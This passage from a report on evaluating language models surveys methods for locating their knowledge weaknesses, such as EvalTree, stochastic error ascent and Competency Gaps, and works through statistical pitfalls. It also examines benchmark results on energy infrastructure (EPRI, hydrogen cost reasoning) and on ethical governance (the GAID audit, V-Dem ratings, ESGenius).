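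A model can also look weak on a branch because of how people scored its answers. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. On a branch about ethical and inclusive communication, GPT-4 ranked well below Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two much smaller models. Many of the instructions on this branch were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. GPT-4 was behaving as its developers intended, so it would be a mistake to report its low ranking as a weakness in ethics.

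### Searching for errors

No method of sorting can find a weakness that the benchmark doesn't test. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, therefore generate new questions from 7.1 million documents in the English Wikipedia. Testing a model on all of them would be far too expensive, so their method, stochastic error ascent, uses earlier errors to decide where to look next. It needs a text collection, a budget and access to the model's replies, which means that it also works for models whose parameters are secret. The steps are:

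1. Draw 40 paragraphs from 13 broad Wikipedia categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write 25 multiple-choice questions on each paragraph, including rewordings of the same question.
3. Put the questions to the tested model. Every paragraph on which it gets more than half wrong becomes an error source.
4. Find the paragraphs most similar to the error sources, comparing document summaries first and then individual paragraphs, and draw 40 of them at random.
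5. Return to step 2 and continue until the budget runs out. Along the way, drop any error source that mostly led to paragraphs the model could answer.

The output is a set of paragraphs on which the model does badly. Song and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each model, a run of 20 rounds produced 20,000 questions. Writing the questions cost about $28 to $33, and answering them cost between $0.35 for GPT-4o mini and $48 for DeepSeek-R1.

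They compared stochastic error ascent with AutoBencher, an earlier system that takes a topic, repeatedly retrieves related pages and builds a difficult benchmark from them. With equal numbers of questions, the eight models had an average error rate of 0.38 on questions from stochastic error ascent and 0.30 on those from AutoBencher. The largest difference they highlight is for DeepSeek-V3, with error rates of 0.42 and 0.26, respectively.

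Song and colleagues also claim that finding each error cost one-ninth as much as with AutoBencher. Better searching can explain only a small part of this difference. Going from 0.30 to 0.38 reduces the cost per error by a factor of about 1.3, so each AutoBencher question must have cost about seven times as much. They also claim a 599-fold saving over Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model invents test tasks without an outside source. This comparison is weaker still, because it counts failed tasks for one method and error-source paragraphs for the other.

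In a control experiment with four of the models, the error rate rose clearly from round to round when the researchers used similar paragraphs, but barely rose when they used random ones instead. A model that fails on one paragraph is therefore more likely to fail on related ones, as one would expect if models have weak domains and not just scattered errors. The error sources for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini were concentrated in culture and the arts, while those for Qwen2.5-72B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B overlapped in health and the natural sciences.

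Five students checked 1,000 of the questions and found every answer in the paragraph the question came from. Errors by the question writer are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the check does not show that Wikipedia was right.

The error rate of 0.38 is not an estimate of how often these models are wrong about Wikipedia, or about any part of it, because the search deliberately picks paragraphs where errors are likely. Imagine a domain of 10,000 paragraphs. A model gets 60% of the questions wrong on 500 paragraphs about power grids and 10% wrong on all the others. Its error rate for the whole domain is

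0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 10% = 12.5%

If the search takes 80% of its questions from the paragraphs on power grids, it finds

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

In another domain, the model might get 20% of the questions wrong on every paragraph. The search would find an error rate of about 20%, so the model would look much stronger in this domain than in the first, although its true error rate is higher here.

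The starting sample also affects which weaknesses the search finds, since 40 paragraphs from 13 categories is only about three per category. If the model happens to answer correctly on the three technology paragraphs, the search may move to other categories and miss its weak spots in technology. To measure how weak the model is in a suspect domain, an evaluator has to draw a new random sample of paragraphs from that domain and ask new questions about them.

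### Grouping questions by the model's own features

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) use the tested model's own activations to find where it is weak, rather than topic labels or similar paragraphs, which reflect how people or other models divide up a subject. They introduced their method, Competency Gaps, in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. It needs scored benchmark answers, access to the model's activations, and a sparse autoencoder whose features have text labels, such as "mathematical addition operator in calculations".

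For each question, a program measures how strongly each feature is active, averaged over the question's tokens so that long questions do not count for more. It then calculates a weighted accuracy for each feature:

score = Σ (m<sub>i</sub> × s<sub>i</sub>) / Σ s<sub>i</sub>

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the average activation of the feature on question i, and m<sub>i</sub> is the result, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a feature for power grids has activations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three questions, and the model gets the first wrong and the other two right. The score is

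(0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5

The score is lower than the plain accuracy of 0.67 because the model failed on the question where the feature was most active. If it had failed only on the question with an activation of 0.2, the score would have been 0.8. With several benchmarks, the program averages the scores, weighting each benchmark equally. It then ranks the features, with suspected weaknesses at the bottom.

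Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Of the ten benchmarks in the main suite, four tested reasoning, two mathematics, two ethics and bias, and only two factual accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, features for programming and for expressing a commitment to help scored highest. Features for cooking times, politely rejecting inappropriate requests, formatting historical dates and checking palindromes were among the lowest. Few of these are knowledge domains like energy infrastructure, which is unsurprising given the mix of benchmarks.

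The method can also identify what a benchmark leaves untested. In the main suite of ten benchmarks, 314 features of Llama 3.1 8B were essentially never active, including one for regulatory classification and compliance requirements. An evaluator who relied on this suite could not have detected a weakness in that part of governance. In MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the researchers found no coverage of the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis.

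They validated the method in several ways. Some of the low-scoring features matched weaknesses that other researchers had already described, such as reasoning about letters and time. This is modest evidence, because the autoencoder has more than 45,000 features and the lowest-scoring ones are likely to include something familiar. An analysis with Gemma's autoencoder produced similar themes, but the individual features did not match one to one.

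Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions, and the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014. But these samples overlap heavily, and for a simple average, the variation between entirely new sets of questions would be about twice as large. They also removed the 100 questions most closely associated with the lowest-scoring features, which raised the median score by 1.3%. Removing questions that a model mostly gets wrong will raise almost any average, so this result is weak evidence that the features identify the right topics.

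Competency Gaps can only find weaknesses in concepts that have a feature in the autoencoder. A model that has learned nothing about a subject may have no feature for it, so the ranking may omit the subjects the model knows least about. The labels may also be wrong, since automated systems write them.

A low score also shows only that a feature tends to be active on questions the model gets wrong. A feature for dates might score badly because the model handles dates poorly, or because dates appear in long and difficult word problems. A language model judged only 4.9% to 34.5% of Llama's features relevant, depending on the benchmark, so most features are incidental to what a benchmark tests. To show that a feature contributes to the errors, researchers would have to intervene on it, as in activation patching.

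### Small samples and false alarms

All these methods can mistake bad luck for a weak domain. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model answers 70% of 40 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 84%. The margin for the difference between two such domains is about 20 points. Reducing the margin for one domain to five points takes about 320 questions.

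AA-Omniscience has on average about 143 questions per topic, which gives a margin of error of about eight points at the same accuracy. Jackson and colleagues have published only 10% of the questions, to keep the rest out of training data. With only the public questions, there are about 14 per topic and the margin is about 24 points. They warn against using the public questions to compare domains.

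The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Often they are not, and the true margin is then larger than the formula gives. For example, the 20,000 questions in a run of stochastic error ascent come from only 800 paragraphs, and many are rewordings of each other. Similarly, most of the Nigerian questions in *NaijaFacts* came from a single survey report.

Testing many domains adds to the risk. Suppose a model is equally good in 20 domains and an evaluator tests each for weakness at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

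1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

With the 42 topics of AA-Omniscience, it would be 88%. The lowest score is also misleading. If the model's true accuracy is 70% in all 20 domains and each has 40 questions, the lowest-scoring domain will score about 56% on average, by chance alone.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 domains, the level falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. With a threshold of 70%, a domain of 40 questions then counts as weak only if the model gets at most 19 right, instead of at most 22. This makes false alarms rare but hides more real weaknesses. EvalTree makes no such correction, although it may test hundreds of branches. Zeng and colleagues leave it to users to allow for this when choosing τ. It is often better to treat the first round as a search and then retest the few suspect domains with new questions.

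### Harder questions or a weaker domain

More questions reduce the effect of chance, but they do not help if the questions in one domain are harder than those in another. Bohacek and colleagues call this the "hard-question confound" and leave it to future work. A common model of test results shows why it is difficult to remove. It gives the probability of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

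where θ is the model's ability in the domain and b the difficulty of the question. Only the difference between the two matters. If every energy question is one unit harder, the results are the same as if the model were one unit weaker on energy, and no number of answers from that model alone can tell these cases apart.

Filtering makes comparisons between domains even less reliable. Suppose 90% of the questions in one domain are easy for leading models, but only 10% in another. After an evaluator removes the easy questions, accuracy may be similar in both domains even though the models are far stronger in the first. Filtering also changes scores over time. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed.

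Results from other models help separate the two explanations. Say a model gets 80% of trade questions right and 55% of energy questions, while ten comparable models average 78% and 52%. The model is slightly above average in both domains, so nothing suggests a weakness specific to it. But all eleven models may have learned from similar text with the same gaps, and a shared gap would lower their scores just as difficult questions would. A user who needs energy figures also still gets a wrong answer 45% of the time, regardless of how other models perform.

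An evaluator can make the domains more comparable by asking the same kind of question in each, such as a percentage for the same countries and years, and scoring the answers with the same tolerance. Some quantities may still be easier to guess than others, such as access to electricity in rich countries. Each domain therefore also needs its own baseline, which is the score of a program that always gives the most typical value.

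## What tests show about energy infrastructure

Questions about energy infrastructure draw on at least four kinds of knowledge, which tend to fail for different reasons:

- **Physical assets**, such as the location, fuel and capacity of a power plant. Many texts mention the largest plants, but a small hydropower station may appear only in a national register, so a model may never have learned its capacity.
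- **Grid codes and standards**, the technical rules for equipment and operators. These differ between countries and change with each edition, so a model can state a real rule for the wrong place. For example, European grids run at 50 hertz and North American ones at 60.
- **Engineering calculation**, where the model has to choose a formula and apply it correctly.
- **Annual figures**, such as a country's total generation. A model may remember an old value better than the current one because more texts repeat it.

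Calculation errors are often the easiest to recognise. The power that a three-phase line carries is

P = √3 × V × I × cos φ

where V is the voltage between two conductors, I the current and cos φ the power factor, which allows for current that does no useful work. At 132 kilovolts, 400 amperes and a power factor of 0.95, the answer is 86.9 MW. A model that forgets √3 gets 50.2 MW, and one that forgets the power factor gets 91.5 MW. The question supplies every figure, so neither error comes from a missing fact about the line. A 10% tolerance band would even accept 91.5 MW.

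### The EPRI benchmark

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit organisation that does research for electricity companies, published a benchmark for the power sector in December 2025. According to the American Public Power Association, it has more than 2,100 questions and answers, which 94 experts produced from public sources, including EPRI's own reports. They cover 35 topics, or about 60 questions per topic if the topics are equally large. EPRI (2026) describes three phases:

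1. Models answer multiple-choice questions without any tools.
2. They answer the same questions with web search.
3. They answer a subset of the questions in their own words, with and without web search.

EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), a set of slides from November, gives scores for four models. In the third phase, these scores are for answers with web search:

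| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with search | Open-ended with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

Each score is the median of three runs. Questions for experienced engineers count twice as much as those for people early in their careers, and questions for specialists count three times as much. Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, but not how much the result depends on which questions the experts wrote.

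The slides also compare nine models' scores on multiple-choice questions, apparently without weighting. GPT-5 and Grok 4 led with 86%, and GPT OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, came last with 76%. EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025), a later summary, reports that the best open-weight models scored about 81%.

### Why scores fall without answer options

Scores in the table fall by 21 to 36 percentage points between the second and third phases. The average drop is 26.5 points, close to the 27 in EPRI's published results. Grok 4 goes from joint first to last, so the models' ranking also depends on the format.

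Guessing explains part of the fall. Suppose each multiple-choice question has four options, a model knows a share k of the answers, and it guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is

k + (1 − k) / 4

GPT-5 scored 67% on open-ended questions and 88% on multiple choice. If it knew the answers to 67% of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest, it would score about 75% on multiple choice. The same calculation predicts 64% for Grok 4, which also scored 88%. Blind guessing therefore accounts for about 8 of the 21 points GPT-5 gained on multiple choice, and 12 of the 36 Grok 4 gained.

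The rest could have several causes. A model may recognise a correct value that it cannot produce unaided, which would be a recall failure. It may also rule out implausible options without knowing the answer. Marking may be stricter for free answers, which can be right in substance but omit a detail that the key requires. EPRI Journal reports that software marked the answers, with expert review as an option for difficult or high-stakes cases. The questions in the third phase may also have been harder than the full set. An evaluator would have to compare both formats on the same questions to exclude this.

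Models scored lowest on the hardest questions. EPRI reports that top models got between 46% and 71% on expert-level questions. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports 63% for GPT-5 on the hardest open-ended questions and 46% to 59% for the other four models, including Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The two accounts may differ because only one includes runs with search, but neither explains the discrepancy.

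### The small gain from web search

Search raised the multiple-choice scores in the table by zero to four points. EPRI's published summary reports a gain of 2–4%. These gains are surprisingly small if the models' main problem was missing facts. In *WorldBench*, search reduced one model's mean error on country statistics by 44%, but it only reduced GPT-5's error rate on EPRI's questions from 13% to 12%.

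All four models reached 88% with search. Most of the remaining multiple-choice errors may come from reasoning or from the questions themselves. If the models failed on the same questions, those questions and their answer key would be worth checking for mistakes. We can't tell from the total scores whether they did, because models with equal scores may fail on different questions.

Another explanation is that search corrected some answers and spoiled others. If it fixed 6% of the answers and made another 5% wrong, accuracy would rise by only one percentage point, even though missing facts had caused a substantial share of the original errors. *EPRI Journal* warns that average gains can hide failures caused by irrelevant or misleading sources. Publishing how many answers changed in each direction would show how often search spoiled correct answers.

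The open-ended scores in the table are even weaker evidence about parametric knowledge, because the models could look things up. An answer may be wrong because the model never learned the fact, didn't search for it, found a bad page or drew the wrong answer from a good one.

### Developments in 2026

EPRI has released little new evidence since then. In March, EPRI (2026) repeated the December figures in a new graphic, and its resource list contains only the original benchmark report. EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* describes the benchmark as live and lets visitors compare models by topic and difficulty. Its main findings still date from December, and newer models have since replaced those in the table.

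EPRI plans to compare general-purpose models with two of its own tools: EPRI.AI, an assistant that searches its research library, and the Energy DSM, a model trained on power-sector data. The comparison could help explain the errors if it uses the same questions. If answers improved with the library but not with ordinary web search, that would suggest the models needed documents they could not find online.

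### Reasoning about energy costs

EPRI's questions mix recall with reasoning. Curcio (2025) tried to test reasoning alone in *Benchmarking Reasoning Reliability in Artificial Intelligence Models for Energy-System Analysis*. The paper's Analytical Reliability Benchmark has eight groups of questions, called cases, mostly about the cost of producing hydrogen. They range from questions about the effect of a single price change to questions with false premises. Each case has 10 to 20 questions, and each model answered about 100 in total.

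One test question is how the cost of hydrogen changes if the price of electricity falls from $50 to $35 per megawatt-hour and everything else stays the same. In the expected answer, electricity makes up about 60% of the cost, so a 30% drop in its price should lower the cost of hydrogen by about 18%. The question includes both prices, but the model has to supply a rough estimate of electricity's share.

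Models had to give a number, a direction of change, a short justification, a confidence level and, optionally, a range. Curcio combined five scores between 0 and 1 for each case:

S = 0.3A + 0.3R + 0.2U + 0.15P + 0.05T

A is accuracy, R the soundness of the reasoning, U the handling of uncertainty, P the correct use of policy rules, and T whether the answer is complete and in the required format. An index from 0 to 100 then combines the cases, weighted by difficulty level.

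An entry labelled "GPT-4 / 5" scored 94.5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 93.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.3 and Llama 3 70B 83.1. Llama scored 0.86 for accuracy, 0.80 for policy rules and 0.76 for uncertainty. Curcio concludes that arithmetic was not the main weakness. Scores were about 12 points lower on the last two cases than on the first two.

The exact index values are hard to trust. Curcio gives only seven weights for the eight cases, and they add up to 1.35 instead of the stated 1. It is also unclear which GPT model produced which answers.

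At least one expected answer is questionable too. Hydrogen costs $3 per kilogram, the electricity price has a volatility of ±20%, and the model must give a 90% range for the cost. The expected range is $2.40 to $3.60. If the price can move by at most 20% and electricity is 60% of the cost, the cost can move by only 12%, from $2.64 to $3.36. If 20% is instead the standard deviation of a normal distribution, the 90% range is

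3 × (1 ± 1.645 × 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 2.41 to 3.59

which is almost the expected answer. But Curcio elsewhere describes the 20% as a band within which the price varies, which fits the narrower range better. A model could therefore lose points for a correct calculation based on a reasonable reading of the question.

Curcio also reviewed a selection of answers by hand and sorted the errors into five classes. Confusing the cost of hydrogen at the plant with its cost after delivery lowered the index most, by an estimated three to five points. Misapplying policy rules lowered it by about three points, choosing the wrong main cost driver by about two, accepting false premises or inventing information also by about two, and choosing ranges badly by one or two. These estimates do not measure how many answers contained each error.

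### Oil and gas

*Assessing the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Oil and Gas Industry* (Castanedo, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of models for the EnergyAI project at ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company. The researchers used a set of multiple-choice questions covering the industry from extraction to refining, and a set of open-ended questions whose answers they assessed for relevance, accuracy and completeness.

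Llama 3.1 405B performed about as well as GPT-4o, and two smaller Llama models, with 70 and 90 billion parameters, did well for their size. But Castanedo and colleagues found notable limitations in every model's knowledge and reasoning. Their abstract doesn't quantify these limitations or separate knowledge gaps from weak reasoning. They recommend adapting models to the industry, but whether extra training would help depends on which of these is the problem.

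### The missing test of energy data

None of these tests systematically covers the capacity of named power plants, the properties of particular grids or countries' annual energy totals. No 2026 test of this kind seems to be publicly available, although one may exist. The closest work is about using models to prepare data. Fulleman's *Using Large Language Models to Support Utility-Scale Capacity Expansion Inputs* explores them as coding partners for assembling data on generators, demand and fuel prices. A model can write good code for processing a list of power plants without having learned any of their capacities.

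The GAID audits do not fill this gap either. Hung's February pilot had no measure of energy infrastructure, and the closest it came was a score for specialised AI infrastructure, such as data centres. None of the 18 indicators in the June audit measures energy infrastructure, because Hung chose them to fit the eight themes of a conference on responsible AI, none of which is energy.

The candidate indicator closest to energy infrastructure was the power capacity of AI clusters, which Hung dropped because it ranked countries in exactly the same order as training compute. His limit was a rank correlation of 0.90, but he did not apply it strictly. He also dropped a measure of data science skills with a correlation of 0.822, yet kept a pair of indicators with a correlation of 0.888.

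If two sets of reference values rank countries identically, only one is needed for the ranking, but both can still be useful for testing a model's knowledge. News reports may often give a cluster's size in megawatts but rarely mention the computation used to train the models it runs, so a model could answer correctly about power capacity but not about training compute. The audited models did worst on training compute and model size, so it would have been useful to know whether they did better on power capacity. However, this indicator would have covered the electricity supply of AI clusters, not a country's power stations or grid.

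### Sorting the errors

The published results allow only a rough sorting:

| Reported result | Likely kind of error | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower scores without answer options (EPRI) | Recall | Guessing and elimination in multiple choice, strict marking, harder questions |
| Wrong main cost driver (Curcio) | Calculation | The model doesn't know typical cost shares |
| Plant cost confused with delivered cost (Curcio) | Misread question | The model doesn't know what each term includes |
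| Misapplied policy rule (Curcio) | Recall or reasoning | The model remembers an older version of the rule |
| Poor numerical analysis (*PS-HalluBench*) | Calculation | A wrong constant or a misread diagram |

None of the tests reports how many answers were outdated, although energy figures change every year. An evaluator could check this by comparing each wrong answer with the values for earlier years. Separate scores for each type of question would also help. Another EPRI project may include calculations, multiple-choice questions and image interpretation, which would allow this breakdown.

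Without this information, a low score is weak evidence of how many facts a model lacks. Llama 4 Maverick got 80% on EPRI's multiple-choice questions but was only 11.0% accurate for the Global North and 15.9% for the Global South in Hung's June audit. The two tests covered different subjects, and choosing from a list is much easier than producing a number within 10% of the reference value.

Follow-up questions can narrow down the causes. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 energy questions wrong. Ten of its answers match the value for an earlier year. Another eight remain wrong when the evaluator supplies all the necessary figures, which suggests faulty calculation. Five describe a different quantity from the one in the question. For the remaining 17, the model may lack the fact or fail to retrieve it. A missing fact is the leading explanation for at most these 17 errors, so calling all 40 knowledge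 gaps would more than double the count. New training text might not fix some of these, because the model may already have learned the fact.

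## What tests show about ethical governance

Many questions about ethical governance have no single right answer, unlike most questions about energy infrastructure, which have one even if the answer key is wrong. An evaluator can look up whether a parliament has passed an AI law or what a reporting standard requires. But the share of people who say AI makes them nervous depends on who was surveyed, when, and how the pollsters worded the question. Scores for government accountability come from experts, and two competent experts may score the same government differently.

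If a model denies the existence of a law that the reference data list, it is wrong unless the data are out of date. An answer three percentage points from a survey figure may be within the survey's margin of error. If the model rates a country's courts lower than the experts did, it may lack facts that they had or weigh the same facts differently.

### How expert ratings become an index

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project publishes the largest collection of data on democracy. Many of its indicators are questions with ordered answers. One measures media bias against opposition parties or candidates on a scale from 0, where the media cover only the official party or no politics, to 4, where they cover all newsworthy parties more or less impartially.

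On average, about six experts rate each country on each indicator. Some are stricter than others, so a plain average would depend partly on who rated the country. V-Dem's measurement model estimates how each expert uses the scale and adjusts for it. If one expert regularly gives a 3 where another gives a 2, the model treats the two ratings as similar evidence.

The experts also disagree more about some countries than others. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each indicator and averaged it by country. This average was about 0.25 for Switzerland and Denmark and about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. For a simple average of six ratings, the margin of error would therefore be about 0.2 points for Denmark and 1 point for Rwanda.

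An index then combines the indicators. The simplest composite index is a weighted average:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>

where the x terms are the indicator scores and the w terms are weights that add up to 1. Take two invented countries with scores from 0 to 100:

| Country | AI laws | Enforcement | Index with equal weights | Index with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
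| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 52 |
| B | 50 | 65 | 57.5 | 60.5 |

Country A has better laws and B enforces its laws better. If enforcement has weight w, A scores 80 − 40w and B scores 50 + 15w, so B overtakes A once w exceeds about 0.55. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 57.5 on the arithmetic mean, but B leads by 57.0 to 56.6 on the geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores. Measurement error could matter just as much. If the experts had put A's enforcement at 35 instead of 40, the two countries would tie at 57.5 on the equally weighted arithmetic mean.

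A model that ranks B above A may therefore not be missing any facts. It might give all four component scores correctly and still disagree with an index that ranks A first.

### What the GAID audit measured as ethics

Weights matter only if the indicators measure the quality the index is named after, which social scientists call construct validity. Its absence is the main weakness of the ethics results in Hung's June audit. The ethics theme includes two opinion questions, one on the benefits of AI products and one on nervousness about them. They cover 34 and 35 countries and supply at most 69 of the audit's observations. No answer to either question is more ethical than another, since people may be nervous because their government regulates AI badly or because a public debate about good regulation has made them aware of the risks. A model could predict both figures well without any information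 on whether a country has an AI regulator.

Other themes have similar problems. Hung measured transparency by a country's number of AI publications and patents and by how often other researchers cite its work. These indicators describe research output, and a country can publish thousands of papers while its agencies keep their own use of AI secret. The only indicator for accountability is the number of references to AI in legislative proceedings, which covers 80 countries, but a parliament can debate AI often without holding anyone to account. The regulation theme, on which the models did best, is closer to ethical governance because it concerns laws and national strategies.

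The Global Index on Responsible AI would fit better. It is GAID's main source of ethics data, but Hung left it out of his main analysis because it first appeared in 2024, after the training cutoffs of two of the four models. Evaluators could now use it to test newer models.

Survey figures also need a wider tolerance than Hung's 10% band. Suppose 40% of 500 respondents in a country say AI makes them nervous, so the band covers answers from 36% to 44%. If the pollsters surveyed another 500 people, sampling error alone would put the new figure outside the band about one time in five.

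Models may also make countries look too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports this problem, using human answers from the Global Study of Everyday Norms as the reference. Suppose the true shares in three countries are 30%, 50% and 70%, and a model answers 45%, 50% and 55%. The model ranks the countries correctly, but only its middle answer falls within the band. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the model knew nothing about the other two countries.

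### Questions about written standards

Answers about what a published standard requires are easier to score. *ESGenius* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 models on 1,136 multiple-choice questions about environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Language models drafted the questions from documents such as climate reports and standards for corporate sustainability reporting, and experts checked them. "Governance" here means corporate governance, including boards, executive pay and shareholder rights, so the results provide little evidence of what models know about how states govern. The headline scores also combine all three ESG areas.

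Most models scored between 55% and 70%, and the best, OpenAI's o3, scored 72.5%. Newer models may do better. He and colleagues then gave 43 open models the passage that each question came from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B improved from 63.8% to 80.5%, which cut its errors by almost half, but it still got about a fifth of the questions wrong. Because the passages contained the answers, these remaining errors must come from misreading, faulty reasoning or flawed questions rather than missing facts.

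This gain is much larger than the gain from web search on EPRI's power-sector questions. The models in that test made fewer errors to begin with, and they had to find the right page themselves, whereas experts had already linked each ESGenius question to its source.

Some of the scores are a poor guide to knowledge. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, got 54.6% right without the passages, although blind guessing among the four options would give 25%. A model this small is unlikely to have stored many details of reporting standards, so it probably picked many of the right options because they sounded plausible. The basic version of Gemma-3 27B scored 21.7%, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 63.6%. Such training is unlikely to have taught it hundreds of facts about ESG, so the basic version more likely failed to answer in the required format.

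No model correctly answered some of the questions. If 50 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is

0.75<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.0000006

Bad luck is not a plausible explanation, even with 1,136 questions. Either the models share a misconception, or the answer key is wrong or debatable. He et al. found that models tended to choose options that repeated words from the question, or to rely on well-known policy frameworks when the question concerned a narrower standard.

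One of these questions asks for the most direct barrier to the use of energy service companies. Models chose regulation or lack of awareness, while the answer key follows a climate report that emphasises unequal information and conflicting incentives within firms. The report's emphasis is a matter of record, but deciding which barrier is most direct takes judgement, so an evaluator who wants to test knowledge of the report should name it in the question.

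### Models as democracy experts

V-Dem provides a more direct test of judgement. Weidmann and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the project's questions and answer scales for 54 indicators in 171 countries in 2023. They left out purely factual questions, such as when a country introduced universal suffrage. GPT-4o declined to answer only 5 of the 9,234 questions, and Llama declined 45.

For each country, Weidmann and colleagues compared the model's scores on the 54 indicators with V-Dem's. The average correlation was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. GPT-4o's scores were 0.28 points lower than V-Dem's on average, and lower in about 80% of countries, while Llama's were 0.5 points higher on average, and higher in 97% of countries. The researchers call these gaps "differences" rather than errors because nobody knows the true values.

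Both models' ratings nearly matched V-Dem's for countries on which the experts agreed, and the gaps grew as the experts disagreed more. The limits of the scale explain only part of this pattern. Denmark is near the top on most indicators, so Llama had little room to overrate it, but GPT-4o had plenty of room to underrate it and did not.

Averaging the two models' scores reduced the mean difference to about 0.1 points because the models happened to lean in opposite directions. Averaging two lenient models would not have removed the leniency. For example, if V-Dem gives a country a 2 and the models give it a 1 and a 3, their average matches V-Dem's score even though neither model's score does.

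Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the test with newer models and 53 of the indicators. The average correlation was 0.63 for GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, and 0.59 for Qwen3.8-27B. JEV, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, reached 0.68. They recalculated GPT-4o's result as 0.63, the same as GPT-6 Luna's. Two years of model development therefore brought little improvement on this task, at least among cheaper models.

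These correlations may also overstate how well the models assess countries, because the models may have learned V-Dem's scores directly. V-Dem published the 2023 data after the training cutoffs of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so these models could not have learned the 2023 scores. Weidmann and colleagues take this to rule out contamination, but a model that had learned the 2022 scores could repeat them and be right wherever the scores hadn't changed. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that all the models did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year. The models may be relying on older information, though countries in upheaval may also be harder to rate.

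### Levels and changes

Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, examined changes over much longer periods. Four models rated the power of the state and of civil society in 12 countries, decade by decade, on scales from 0 to 10. For each decade, the model first listed important events and then gave its scores, with its scores for earlier decades in view. Songhori compared the ratings by Claude Opus 4.8 with two V-Dem measures, using rank correlation. The table gives six of the countries and the average over all 12, calculated from his results:

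| Country | Society, level | Society, change | State, level | State, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| France | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Chile | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| United Kingdom | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Iran | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| United States | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Average of 12 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The correlations for levels are often high because both series follow the same long trend. If a model and V-Dem both show civil society growing stronger over two centuries, their levels will correlate even if they disagree about when that growth occurred. Comparing decade-to-decade changes removes this trend, and the agreement weakens. The averages are rough because three of the countries have only six periods each, which leaves at most five changes to compare.

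The weak agreement on the state is poor evidence of what the model knows. Songhori asked about a state's general capacity, including taxation and administration, but the V-Dem measure covers only its authority over territory. Even Iran in the 1880s scores near the top of that measure, so there was little change for the model to match. Similarly, the correlation for American civil society is negative because V-Dem rates it as high and nearly constant throughout.

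The four models agreed fairly well about the changes, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Shared training text could produce this agreement even if all four were wrong. They may also know the theory behind the exercise, which comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's book *The Narrow Corridor*. In its notes on Britain in the 1830s, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned how the book classifies the period.

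An early test had the same problem with mismatched measures. *Evaluating and Improving Value Judgments in AI* (You and Suh, 2023) had GPT-4 complete sentences about 45 countries, such as one on how people with disabilities feel towards their government, with a single word. People then ranked the words from positive to negative, and the researchers compared the rankings with official figures. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.94.

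The lowest correlation was for the question about disability, which they compared with total social spending. GPT-4 favoured the Nordic countries, while spending was higher in Western Europe, Japan and Canada. But the question was about people's feelings, which spending does not measure. High correlations can be misleading for the same reason. GPT-4's answers about how societies treat immigrants correlated at 0.87 with the number of permanent immigrants, yet a country can admit many immigrants and treat them badly. You and Suh declined to call either GPT-4 or the data wrong.

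### Ignorance or a different judgement

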